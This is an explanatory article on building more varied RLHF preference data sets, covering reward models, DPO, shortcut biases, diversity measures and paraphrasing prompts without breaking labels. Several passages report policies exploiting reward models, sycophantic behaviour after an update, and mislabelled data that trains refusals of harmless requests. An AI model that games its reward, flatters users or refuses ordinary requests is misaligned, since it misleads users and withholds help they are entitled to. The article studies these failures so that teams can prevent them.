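# Diversifying RLHF training sets with paraphrased prompts and synthetic data

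## What an RLHF training set contains and where variety matters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it when nobody can write down a rule for a good answer but most people can recognise one. For example, a reader comparing two letters of apology can usually say which is more tactful, but no simple program can check for tact. Developers collect thousands of such choices and train the model towards the kind of answer that people picked.

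The choices are expensive because a person has to read at least two answers to make each one. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his RLHF textbook, Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at around $500,000 and expects buyers to discard a larger share of the early batches than of the later ones. A team with less money can try to get more from the judgements it already has by rewording its prompts, having a model write new prompts and answers, or letting a model do the choosing. Whether any of this helps depends on what the training set lacks.

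### From prompts to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Most of the prompts, the texts that users give the model, came from customers trying earlier versions in OpenAI's online test interface, and about 40 hired contractors wrote the rest. The contractors also wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and supervised training on those answers produced a starting model that could follow instructions.

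A contractor then ranked between four and nine of the model's responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking breaks down into preference pairs. A pair consists of one prompt, two responses, and a label that marks one response as chosen and the other as rejected. Four ranked responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36, but pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs into the data as independent examples, the model they were training overfitted within a single pass. This risk is relevant to efforts to enlarge a data set with little new feedback.

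The pairs train a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt x and a response y and returns one number, r(x, y). The link between the numbers and the labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores:

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here y_w is the chosen response (w for "winner"), y_l is the rejected one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the prompt asks how to get red wine out of a wool rug, and the reward model scores the chosen response 1.5 and the rejected response 0.5. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that a person would pick the chosen response 73% of the time. The training loss for this pair is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, about 0.31. If the two scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.27 and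 the loss 1.31. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the average loss over all pairs.

Only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same 73%. The label is also relative. Lambert points out that the chosen response may be wrong, as long as it is less wrong than the alternative.

In the last step, the language model, now called the policy, writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO) for this. They also subtracted from the score a penalty that grows as the policy's probabilities drift from those of the starting model. The penalty is there because a reward model is reliable only on text that resembles its training data.

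Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the policy's own probabilities, relative to those of the starting model, can serve as r in the Bradley-Terry formula. A team can then train the policy directly on preference pairs, with an ordinary classification loss and no reinforcement learning.

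### Which prompts need a person

InstructGPT used separate sets of prompts for its two feedback steps. Each of the 33,000 prompts for the reward model needed a person to rank responses, as would any prompt added to that set. The 31,000 prompts for policy optimization had no human labels because the reward model did the scoring, so adding more would require only extra computing.

Basic DPO has no place for unlabelled prompts, since every prompt needs a labelled pair of responses. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) created these pairs without human review. They sampled five responses to each prompt, scored them with an already trained reward model, and used the best and the worst as a DPO pair.

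Unlabelled prompts are easy to add to policy optimization, but the reward model's scores for the responses are only as good as the labels it was trained on. Suppose a team's labelled pairs are all about cooking and travel, and it adds 5,000 prompts about tenancy law. The reward model will score every response, but it will be extrapolating from cooking and travel. The drift penalty is little help because it limits how far the policy's responses move from the starting model's, which doesn't make the reward model more accurate on unfamiliar topics.

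### The parts that can vary

Prompts determine which topics and tasks the training set covers. Of InstructGPT's customer prompts, 45.6% asked the model to generate text, 12.4% were open questions and 11.2% asked for brainstorming. Over 96% of the whole data set was in English. To keep a few heavy users from dominating, Ouyang and colleagues took at most 200 prompts from each user and removed prompts that shared a long opening.

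Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on roughly a million examples from each of FLAN and T0, two compilations of public language tasks phrased as instructions, and compared the resulting models with their own starting model, which was trained on about 13,000 prompts. On customers' prompts, labellers preferred the FLAN model's response to the starting model's only 29.8% of the time, and the T0 model's 26.8% of the time. They attribute this partly to coverage, meaning how much of the range of prompts met in use is present in the training set. Public data sets lean towards tasks that a program can grade, such as classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of what customers wanted. The answers in the training data also differed, though, so the difference in prompts can't explain the whole result.

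Responses vary with the model that writes them. Lambert advises collecting pairs of responses from the policy itself or a closely related model ("on-policy" responses). He reasons that each model has characteristic phrasing, and that labels are most useful when they apply to that phrasing. He adds that the need for this is not well documented.

Labels have less room to vary. Labellers may rank several responses, score each from 1 to 5, or mark on an eight-point scale how strongly they prefer one response to another, but most teams reduce the result to pairs of chosen and rejected responses before training.

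Labellers also differ from one another. InstructGPT's labellers agreed 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on data from four-fifths of the labellers. The models predicted those labellers' preferences with 72.4% accuracy and the remaining fifth's with 69.6%. The drop is small, but all the labellers had passed the same screening, so the test can't show how well the labels generalize to users at large. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies the textbook, leaves open whether disagreement between labellers is noise or a signal that averaging would discard.

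### What narrow data does to the reward model

A label records which response won but not why. As Lambert says, it combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and the labeller's own taste into a single number. The reward model has to infer the reasons from patterns across many pairs, and it can't distinguish patterns that coincide. If the winning response is nearly always both more accurate and longer, a reward model that measures only length will get nearly every training label right.

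Researchers call a feature like this a shortcut. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) lists verbosity, tone and sycophancy (flattering agreement with the user) as examples. A narrow training set makes shortcuts likely because it lacks pairs that contradict them, such as a short, accurate answer preferred over a long, padded one.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) looked for shortcuts in four reward models trained on the same open collection of response pairs. In a sample of 2,500 of those pairs, when only one response contained a list, labellers had chosen it 65.5% of the time. For technical jargon the figure was 54.4%, close to chance. The researchers then had a language model rewrite responses so that the two in a pair differed mainly in one feature, and compared the reward models' choices with the majority vote of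 three people. The reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time on jargon, but only about 15% of the time on lists, because people liked lists too.

The strong tilt in the data came with little damage, and the faint one with a great deal. A team can find the tilts by counting features in its chosen and rejected responses, but it can't tell from the counts which tilts will do damage. This part of the study is also correlational, so it shows that tilted data and skewed reward models occur together but not that the data caused the skew.

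Zhang and colleagues removed every example with a list from a preference data set and trained a reward model on the rest. When two responses differed only in that one was formatted as a list, this model scored the list higher 51% of the time, which is close to chance. They then added a few pairs in which the list was always the preferred response. The figure rose to 71.5% when these pairs made up 0.14% of the data (14 in 10,000) and to 77.5% when they made up 0.7% (70 in 10,000).

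The earlier cleaning must be part of the reason so few pairs had such a large effect. The added pairs were the reward model's only evidence about lists, so nothing in the other 99% of the data contradicted them. A set in which lists sometimes win and sometimes lose would presumably have been less affected, which is one of the most direct arguments for variety in this literature.

### What the policy then does with a shortcut

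A reward model's bias toward lists matters in RLHF because the policy is trained to increase the reward model's scores. It would be a minor flaw if the reward model only graded finished work. Lambert's *Over Optimization* describes reinforcement learning as an optimizer strong enough to extract every possible increase in reward from its environment, and the policy can gain reward more easily by adding bullet points than by learning more about wool rugs.

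Zhang and colleagues measured the effect by training policies against reward models that they had deliberately biased towards lists and bold text. DPO on a fixed batch of pairs made the policy use more of both. PPO increased their use further, as did a form of DPO that keeps sampling new responses from the current policy. One round of this second form of DPO on 20,000 prompts produced about as much bias as the fixed batch with 60,000. Even the reward model trained on cleaned data increased the policy's use of formatting.

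The same thing can happen with habits worse than formatting. Lambert's *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* describes an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o endorse almost anything users told it. The training run had looked good on OpenAI's own metrics, but the company withdrew the update after three days.

Deleting the pairs that contain an unwanted feature is a poor remedy. When Zhang and colleagues removed all pairs with lists or bold text, they lost 57% of their data, and the reward model's accuracy on a benchmark of difficult chat comparisons fell from 71.4% to 64.4%. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead added data by rewriting rejected responses to contain more of an unwanted feature and keeping them marked as rejected. After further training on this data, the reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% with no loss of general accuracy, though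 disagreement rose slightly for lists and for sycophancy.

That gain is modest, and it may be smaller than it appears. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting for one feature, such as length, can push the policy towards another feature that tends to occur with it. The usual tests miss this because they don't use the responses that the policy writes after training.

### A team with $5,000 left

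Take an invented team that has 10,000 human-labelled pairs on 10,000 prompts, one pair for each, and $5,000 left to spend. That is a hundredth of Lambert's smaller contract. It could buy or make four things:

- **Paraphrases.** A model rewords the existing prompts, and each rewording keeps the old pair of responses and the old label. This adds variety in how users phrase a request. It takes no new human labels, provided the meaning has survived.
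- **New prompts.** A model writes prompts on topics and tasks that the set lacks. They can go straight into policy optimization, where the reward model scores the responses, but to teach the reward model anything they need pairs and labels of their own.
- **Synthetic pairs.** Models write the responses, and a judge, meaning a language model asked to choose between them, supplies the label. This adds variety in the responses, and it also brings in whatever shortcuts the judge has.
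- **Fresh human labels.** People compare new pairs. Nothing else on the list adds information about what people prefer, and at any realistic price per label the money will run out long before the team has doubled its set.

These four have different effects. Suppose the longer response won in 7,000 of the team's 10,000 pairs. Adding nine paraphrases of every prompt would bring the set to 100,000 pairs, but the longer response would still win 70% of them, because the new pairs reuse the original responses and labels.

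## Measuring diversity and choosing what to add

Before adding anything, a team has to find out which kinds of prompt its users send and its training set lacks.

### Finding the gaps

The team tags every training prompt by topic, task, language, length, difficulty and risk (the harm a bad response could do). It tags a sample of real users' prompts in the same way and compares each tag's share of the two sets. A language model can do most of the tagging, as long as a person checks a few hundred tags.

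Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, had a language model sort five open preference data sets into 12 task categories. One of the five contained only code. In the other four, requests for information made up between 37% and 51% of the prompts, while editing, role play, brainstorming and planning typically made up 2–6% each. By comparison, brainstorming made up 11.2% of InstructGPT's customer prompts. The comparison is rough because the two studies defined their categories differently and InstructGPT's customers were early adopters, but a shortfall of about half is worth looking for.

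Suppose the invented team with 10,000 labelled pairs tags those prompts and 400 prompts from its logs:

| Task | Training set | Logged use |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 52% | 35% |
| Code | 20% | 10% |
| Writing and editing | 12% | 28% |
| Planning | 4% | 12% |
| Other | 12% | 15% |

With 400 logged prompts, a share of 12% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. The gaps in planning and writing are therefore real, but the one in "other" may be due to chance.

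A set can also lack particular combinations of tags. It may have plenty of Spanish prompts and plenty of prompts about code, but no Spanish questions about code. Crossing all the tags at once soon leaves too few prompts in each cell (12 tasks, 5 languages and 3 levels of difficulty make 180 cells, with an average of 56 of the team's prompts in each), so it is more practical to cross two tags at a time.

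Logged use is an imperfect target. People stop asking a model for things it does badly, so the logs underrepresent the areas that need work. Frequency also doesn't reflect the stakes. If one prompt in 500 is about drug doses, a proportional set of 10,000 would have 20 such prompts, which is probably too few.

Cleaning a data set can leave it short of some kinds of prompts. Djuhera and colleagues built a 170,000-pair mixture from their five sets by keeping well-written prompts whose labels agreed with an independent reward model. A Llama model trained on it scored 79.38 on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, against 80.35 with the best of the original sets. They attributed the drop to a loss of information-seeking and reasoning prompts. The score rose to 80.19 after they added 17,000 maths and code pairs, and to 81.13 after they added another 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning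 pairs.

A second model showed the same pattern, but the published task shares don't match the number of pairs reportedly added. Adding 3,000 pairs to reach 190,000 can raise a category's share by at most 1.6 percentage points, while the reported rise for information seeking is 5.3. The scores support re-tagging a set after every round of filtering, but they can't show that refilling the categories caused the gain.

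### Three measures of variety

Tags only reveal gaps in categories that somebody thought of. Several other measures work directly on the text, and they measure different aspects of diversity. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes how many kinds of text a set contains (variety), how evenly the texts are spread over those kinds (balance), and how different the kinds are from each other (disparity). The invented team's 4% of planning prompts is a problem of balance, while having no Spanish at all would be a problem of variety.

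**Distinct n-grams.** An n-gram is a run of n words. The measure divides the number of different n-grams in a set by the total number. Take the two-word runs in these prompts:

- How do I get red wine out of a wool rug?
- What removes a merlot stain from woollen carpet?
- How do I get out of a gym contract?

The two rug prompts share no two-word sequences, so all 17 of their sequences are distinct and they score 1. The wine and gym prompts share five, so 13 of their 18 are distinct and they score 0.72. The paraphrases therefore score higher for diversity than the two different questions. The score also tends to fall as a set grows, because common phrases recur, so it can only be compared between sets of similar size.

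**Cluster coverage.** An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A clustering algorithm can use those lists to sort real users' prompts into, say, 200 groups. Coverage is the share of groups in which the training set has at least a few prompts, perhaps five. If the set has that many in 150 groups, coverage is 75%, and somebody can read the users' prompts in the other 50 to see what is missing.

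Of the three measures, this is the only one that compares the set with real use. Its weakness is that the result depends on how the groups are chosen. With 20 groups instead of 200, almost any set would have full coverage. It also counts a group with five training prompts the same as one with 5,000. The result depends on the embedding model too. When Su and colleagues swapped in one built to capture writing style, the diversity measures they were testing could no longer track differences in topic.

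**The Vendi score.** Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted a measure that ecologists use to count species. It starts from a table K that holds the similarity of every prompt to every other, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. For n prompts, the score is

VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of K/n. These are n numbers that describe how far the prompts vary independently of one another. None is negative and they add up to 1, so the formula can treat them as shares and take their entropy, which is highest when the shares are equal. The result reads as an effective number of different prompts. It is n when the prompts have nothing in common and 1 when they are all the same.

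For two prompts with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. If s is 0, both are 0.5, the entropy is 0.693, and the score is 2. If s is 0.9, they are 0.95 and 0.05, the entropy is 0.199, and the score is about 1.22. Adding a close paraphrase to a single prompt therefore raises the score by about 0.22, compared with 1 for a prompt with zero similarity.

Further paraphrases add even less. Ten wordings of one request, with pairwise similarity 0.9, have a Vendi score of 1.65. Adding nine such paraphrases of each of ten unrelated prompts increases the number of prompts from 10 to 100 but raises the score only from 10 to 16.5. Adding ninety new unrelated prompts instead would raise it to 100. Extra data can even lower the score. Two unrelated prompts score 2, but adding an exact copy of one reduces the score to 1.89 because the set is then weighted toward that prompt.

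The Vendi Score doesn't measure whether prompts resemble real use, so a set of wildly varied prompts that no user would send scores very well. Gibberish would too, and Friedman and Dieng advise pairing the score with a measure of quality. With the usual similarity between embeddings, the score also can't exceed the embedding's number of dimensions. If a common model that produces 384 numbers per text is used, the maximum is 384 effective prompts, however large the set.

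Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding-based measures on Wikipedia sentences. They built series of data sets in which only the number of topics, their balance or their distance from each other changed, and checked whether each measure ranked the sets correctly. Average distance between pairs, the most popular measure, did worse than several others. The best was Graph Entropy, which summarises a network built from the embeddings. Its average rank correlation with the true order was 0.88, compared with 0.77 for the Vendi score. No measure was reliable for all three properties. The researchers used English sentences rather than prompts, and didn't examine whether a higher score leads to a better model.

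### More prompts or more responses

A team with a fixed number of annotations has to choose between labelling two responses to many prompts and labelling more responses to fewer prompts. Song, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared the two in *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*. They counted each response in a ranking as one annotation, so 24,000 prompts with two responses each used as many annotations as 12,000 with four.

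They trained the models with preference ranking optimization (PRO), which teaches a model to favour the best response over all the others, then the second best over the remainder, and so on down the ranking. The scores below come from a reward model:

| Prompts × responses | LLaMA-7B | OPT-1.3B |
|---|---|---|
| 24,000 × 2 | 55.16 | 53.78 |
| 16,000 × 3 | 55.89 | 54.67 |
| 12,000 × 4 | 57.50 | 55.30 |
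| 3,000 × 2 | 53.31 | 50.13 |
| 2,000 × 3 | 53.00 | 50.76 |
| 1,500 × 4 | 55.25 | 52.28 |

Four responses per prompt scored higher than two in every column, at both budgets. The evidence for three is weaker. Three scored slightly lower than two at the smaller budget and 0.73 points higher at the larger one. That gain means little, because Song and colleagues trained each LLaMA model only once and the scores are noisy. With four responses per prompt, the model scored 57.50 on 12,000 prompts, 56.42 on 16,000 and 57.26 on 24,000, swings of about a point.

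The experiment is also only indirect evidence for decisions about human labels. Both models are small and old. The original data had two responses per prompt, and Song and colleagues generated the rest with two other models, so the longer rankings also included responses from more sources. A reward model produced all the rankings, replacing the original human choices, and a second reward model from the same open project scored the results. GPT-4's comparisons supported the same conclusion, but no people took part in the ranking or scoring. People might also find it harder to rank four responses than to judge two pairs, and the accounting does not include this possible difference in effort.

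Song and colleagues suspected that prompts looked less valuable because a raw count is a bad measure of their diversity. They proposed

d = r_unique × m^p

where r_unique is the share of distinct n-grams, m is the number of prompts, and p makes each extra prompt count for less. They used two-word runs and set p to 0.5. For one set of 12,000 prompts d was 18.86, which means that about 17% of its two-word runs were distinct.

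They report that performance rises linearly with d. Across 24 subsets of 1,500 to 36,000 prompts, the linear fit for PRO had a mean squared error of 0.000028, against 0.00012 for a linear fit on the number of prompts. The number of prompts is a weak baseline, though, because performance levels off as data grows. Any formula that also levels off should fit better, and the square root of m might have done nearly as well without the n-grams.

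Song and colleagues tested d more directly by using it to choose data. They started with 6,000 prompts, added 6,000 more with little n-gram overlap, and compared the result with a random set of 12,000. The chosen set scored higher on five of six measures, by between 0.07 and 0.87 points, and 0.44 points lower on the other.

### What later tests found

Results on mathematics point the other way. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) trained reward models on up to 11,000 questions with up to 40 solutions each, and reports that more questions consistently beat more solutions per question at the same training-set size. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) draws a similar conclusion for reward models that grade each step of a solution, though the two data sets it compared, one of which had 7,500 problems, also differed in source and labeller.

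The two findings may be compatible, since Song and colleagues went from two responses to four, while the mathematics study went from five to 40. A third or fourth response can show the model a kind of mistake that the first two didn't contain, whereas the thirtieth solution to the same equation probably repeats an earlier mistake. Nobody seems to have tested both ranges on the same task.

Extra responses also have to be good. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) tried to get more varied responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by asking for them or by making the model's word choice more random. Both methods lowered the quality of the responses, as measured by a reward model, and the trained policy got worse.

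In policy optimization, responses need no human labels, so the trade-off between more prompts and more responses per prompt depends on compute. A mathematical bound in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) strongly favours more prompts when every response takes the same compute. If each new prompt takes extra compute, the best number of responses per prompt rises with the two-thirds power of the ratio of that extra compute to the compute per response, so an eightfold increase in the ratio calls for four times as many responses. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) found in training runs that the best number of responses per problem grows with the compute budget and then levels off. It varied the number of problems in each batch, which is different from the variety of the whole training set.

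In the largest test of simply adding prompts, Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance added five million prompts to an existing million and saw no improvement (*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). The new prompts were mostly maths, coding, instruction following and creative writing, all of which the first million already contained.

The reward model rated responses to about 90% of the new prompts above a reference response. When the researchers read those responses, they found that many were worse than the reference and had exploited the reward model. They kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores, after adjusting for differences between subjects. Training on these plus the original million prompts raised a large model's score on a hard test set from 34.0 to 35.1. Keeping 20% or 50% gave worse results. In a further run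 that also put maths and coding first, human evaluators' overall score rose from 64.4 to 67.6.

Shifting the mix towards one subject can backfire too. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) added 20,000 maths and 20,000 code prompts to a general set, then cut the total back to about 61,000. Maths and code didn't improve consistently, and overall performance tended to drop. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, reports that reinforcement learning on precise-instruction prompts alone raised IFEval scores but lowered scores on a general chat test, while a mix of subjects kept both high. Training reward was lower with the mix, which suggests that variety left the policy less room to exploit any single scorer.

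These later results contradict Song and colleagues' finding on prompts versus responses, at least in mathematics. They also provide little evidence that adding prompts in bulk helps. A new prompt seems most useful when the training set has few similar prompts and the reward signal for it is reliable.

### Matching the gap to the remedy

What to add depends on whether an existing label also applies to the missing case. If a user's unfamiliar prompt should get the same response as a prompt already in the set, a paraphrase of the existing prompt is enough. If it should get a different response, the set needs a new prompt. If the prompts are fine but the preferred responses all share some trait, only new responses can break that pattern.

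| Gap | What to add | Where the label comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar requests in unfamiliar wording, such as slang or long preambles | Paraphrases | The old pair, once somebody has checked that the meaning survived |
| A missing topic or task | New prompts with new pairs | A judge, with people checking a sample |
| Chosen responses that share a shortcut such as length | New responses to existing prompts, including pairs that contradict the shortcut | A judge without the same bias, or people |
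| Prompts that have become too easy for the policy | New prompts on which it scores low, after removing broken ones | The existing reward model, if it is reliable on that subject |
| High-risk or disputed subjects, or a language the judge handles badly | A small number of carefully chosen prompts | People |

The invented team would need about 910 new planning prompts, each with a labelled pair, to raise planning from 4% to 12% of the set. To lower the longer response's share of wins from 70% to 60%, it would need about 1,670 more pairs in which the shorter response wins, and these can use prompts the team already has.

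## Paraphrasing prompts and checking that the label still holds

Suppose a team has a language model write 40,000 paraphrases, an average of four for each of its 10,000 labelled prompts. The team attaches each original prompt's responses and label to its paraphrases, which adds 40,000 preference pairs without paying for new judgements. Some of the labels will be wrong, because rewording a prompt can change which response is better.

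### When a label can be copied

The team can copy a preference label to a paraphrased prompt only if the same response would still be preferred under the new wording. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, uses the fact that the best response depends on the prompt. For each set of four responses in different styles, a model writes four prompts, each calling for a different response from the set.

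If a paraphrase keeps a prompt's meaning, the same response usually still wins, but not always. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, gives "My chihuahua is sick" and "My dog is sick" as sentences that are roughly equivalent in many settings. The same response probably wins for both if the user asks how to comfort the animal, but the breed matters a great deal if the user asks how much medicine to give.

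Here are four invented rewordings that break a label:

- "Explain in two sentences how a heat pump works" becomes "How does a heat pump work?" The labeller chose a two-sentence response over a five-paragraph one. Without the limit the longer response may be better, and the copied label rewards brevity that nobody requested.
- "my dog died this morning, what do I do with his insulin" becomes "What is the correct way to dispose of unused veterinary insulin?" The chosen response opened with condolences, which now make no sense. The rejected one went straight to the disposal rules.
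- "How do I read my ex's emails without her noticing?" becomes "How do I get back into an email account?" The chosen response was a refusal, so the copied label trains the model to refuse a harmless question.
- "Is this too blunt: 'Send me the file today'?" becomes "Does this sound too direct: 'Please forward the file by this evening'?" The chosen response explains why "send me" sounds like an order, but those words have gone.

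All four paraphrased prompts read naturally and stay on topic, so a person skimming them would probably approve them. A reviewer can see the fault only by reading the prompt alongside the two responses.

### Copying, regenerating and relabelling

If the old label no longer fits, the simplest fix is to drop the paraphrase. If the new wording is worth keeping, the team can regenerate the responses or relabel the old ones.

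Regenerating means sampling new responses to the paraphrased prompt. This removes stale quotations and mismatched tone, but the old label doesn't apply to the new responses. A judge or a person has to label the new pair, which takes as much work as labeling a pair for an entirely new prompt.

Relabelling keeps the two old responses and has a judge or a person choose again under the new wording. But two labellers often disagree even when the wording hasn't changed, as InstructGPT's did. Having the same judge compare the pair under both wordings, and flagging the pair if the judge's choice changes, is more informative.

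Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, made this comparison with a DPO-trained model as the judge. They translated the prompts from English into Chinese and back, but left the responses unchanged because rewriting them could change the preference between them. The model preferred the same response under both wordings in 94.11% of pairs from a summarization data set and 97.20% of pairs from a set of chatbot dialogues.

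Those figures probably overstate the method's reliability. They cover only the pairs on which the model was at least 60% confident, which were 71% of the summaries and 56% of the dialogues. Even on those pairs, the model's choice under the original wording matched the data set's label only 83% of the time for summaries and 76% for dialogues, so it was more consistent than accurate. At a 70% confidence threshold, agreement between the wordings rose to 97.83% for summaries and 98.51% for dialogues. This suggests that paraphrasing is most likely to change the model's preference when the two responses are close in quality, and that labels are safest to copy when one response is clearly better.

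Paraphrases that go only into policy optimization avoid the problem, because they have no label to copy.

### Ways to reword a prompt

| Method | What it varies | What it tends to break |
|---|---|---|
| Free rewording by a language model | Vocabulary and sentence structure | Limits and small details; risky requests may come out milder |
| Back-translation (into another language and back) | Vocabulary and word order | Idioms, wordplay, names and quoted text |
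| Change of register or dialect | Formality, grammar and slang | The tone that a good response should match |
| Typos | Spelling and punctuation | Numbers, names, code, and any task about spelling |
| Change of template | The standard instruction around the content | Format requirements, in every prompt that uses the template |

Asking a model to paraphrase without specifying a kind of change is the easiest method, but it produces a narrow range of styles. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 paraphrase benchmark questions this way, then sorted the results with automatic rules. Most were classified as formal style or synonym substitution, though the shares are rough because the rules let through many false positives. A team that lacks prompts in slang should ask for slang explicitly, since free paraphrasing probably won't produce any.

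It is hard to change a prompt's register without changing anything else. The example of formal style that Chataigner and colleagues gave the models changes "my lil guy" to "my companion", which loses the hint that the writer means a small child or a pet.

In their rewordings into African American English, GPT-4o changed only about 5% of the words, compared with 22% for DeepSeek, and none of the three people who checked the results had expertise in the dialect. One automatic check for naturalness removed text to which a small language model assigned low probability. Such a filter can remove the variety that a team set out to add. This one did the most harm on dialect, possibly because the small model was biased against it.

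Templates are the easiest to check by hand because a person needs to find a mistake only once, even though it spreads to every prompt built on the template. *State of What Art?* (2024) used GPT-3.5-Turbo and manual filtering to produce an average of 240 usable instructions per task in one benchmark and 175 in another. The drawback is that the content inside the template doesn't vary.

Adding typos doesn't require a language model, since a short program can swap or drop letters. The program should skip digits, because a typo that turns 50 mg into 500 mg changes the question.

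### From seed prompt to screened paraphrase

The team starts by choosing seed prompts, the existing prompts to reword. It should leave out prompts where the task depends on the exact wording, such as proofreading, translation and puns. It can write more versions of prompts where labellers strongly preferred one response, and few or none where the responses were nearly tied.

Next comes the instruction to the model. Published instructions contain several useful safeguards. The one in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) keeps questions in question form and rules out negations. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) forbids new information, and *reWordBench* (2025) insists on completely the same meaning. Chataigner and colleagues protected words in brackets and let the model return a sentence unchanged if no safe rewording existed. An instruction for preference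 data might combine these:

> Reword this request as a different user might type it. Keep every limit on length, format, language and audience. Keep all names, numbers, code and quoted text exactly as they are. Do not answer the request or add information. Do not make it safer, more polite or clearer than it is. If you cannot reword it without changing what a good answer would be, return it unchanged.

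The word "safer" is there because of an instruction in Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They studied whether a reward model's accuracy on a test set predicts how good a policy trained against it will be, and whether the prediction gets worse when the test prompts differ from the policy's. They had GPT-4o paraphrase a growing share of the test prompts, which they described as changing the expression but not the meaning. But they didn't tell GPT-4o to keep the meaning, and if a prompt was safety-related, they told it to "paraphrase it into a new safe prompt".

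Safety was one of the test set's five categories. If GPT-4o followed the instruction, it turned requests for help with a crime into requests for something harmless, which is a different task. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy became a steadily worse predictor for policies trained with PPO as they paraphrased more prompts. Some of that decline may come from changed tasks rather than changed wording. Their experiment used a reward model in place of human judgement, so the altered prompts were not necessarily mislabelled. A team that paraphrased prompts with the same instruction and kept the original human labels would have refusals marked as the best responses to harmless prompts.

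A team that generates more versions of each prompt than it needs is more likely to get at least one that is valid. Chataigner and colleagues requested up to five versions of each sentence. Only 62% of DeepSeek's synonym substitutions were valid, but 98% of the original sentences had at least one valid version.

Embedding similarity can serve as a first screen for paraphrases. Chataigner and colleagues rejected paraphrases whose similarity to the original was below 0.75, a threshold they tuned against human judgements. A cutoff like this removes paraphrases that are off topic, but it is poor at catching small edits that greatly change the meaning. For example, Wahle points out that dropping "not" from "Do not postpone what you seek to do" reverses its meaning.

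A language model therefore has to read what is left. An early screening instruction, in *Knowing What LLMs DO NOT Know* (2023), had a model mark each reworded question as "Same" or "Contradicted". The heat pump question would probably pass, since a missing limit doesn't contradict anything. For preference data, the screening model should see both prompts and both responses, and answer specific questions:

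1. Does the new prompt keep every limit, name, number and quotation?
2. Is it as risky as the old one?
3. Does it call for the same tone?
4. Would the chosen response still win?

A "no" to any of them removes the paraphrase.

A useful paraphrase keeps the meaning but changes much of the wording, so the team also has to remove near-copies, which pass every check on meaning but add almost nothing. It could discard any version that shares more than, say, 80% of its two-word sequences with the seed or with a version it has already kept.

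Finally, each paraphrase needs a record of its seed, the model and instruction that produced it, its screening results and the source of its label. The team can then keep paraphrases of test items out of training and, if a seed's label turns out to be wrong, find every paraphrase that inherited it.

### How often paraphrases fail

The most encouraging figures come from reworded responses. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, had GPT-4.1 rewrite 400 responses with as little overlap in wording as possible. They read 40 of the rewrites and found that 39 kept their meaning. The failure came from a prompt with a single correct answer, such as the name of a country, where any rewording would make the answer wrong. GPT-5 mini checked all 400 and flagged 9 as possibly invalid.

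One failure in 40 is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 13%, so the hand check is weak evidence by itself. The result also doesn't apply to prompts, because a prompt sets the standard for both responses, and losing three words from it can reverse the label. Razin and colleagues checked whether each response had kept its meaning, not whether the chosen one would still be preferred.

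Reworded prompts have done worse. In *State of What Art?*, a person checked GPT-3.5-Turbo's rewordings of prompt templates and found 90% correct for one benchmark and roughly 84% for the other. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes.

Chataigner and colleagues had people judge 4,452 rewordings of the background text in prompts about gender bias. Only about 33% of GPT-4o's attempts to switch between active and passive voice were valid, and 39% of DeepSeek's. Rewordings also failed if they sounded unnatural or changed more than the instruction allowed, so these percentages don't measure how often the meaning changed. The judges also found some decisions hard. Agreement between two of them, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.75 to 0.93 on prepositions but only 0.16 to 0.23 on synonyms.

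Human judges found that 93% of the formal versions accepted by the automatic filter were valid. For changes of voice, only 43% of the accepted versions were valid, barely better than with no filter.

None of these checks had people look at a reworded prompt alongside the old pair of responses, which a team would need before relying on copied labels.

### Counting the wrong labels

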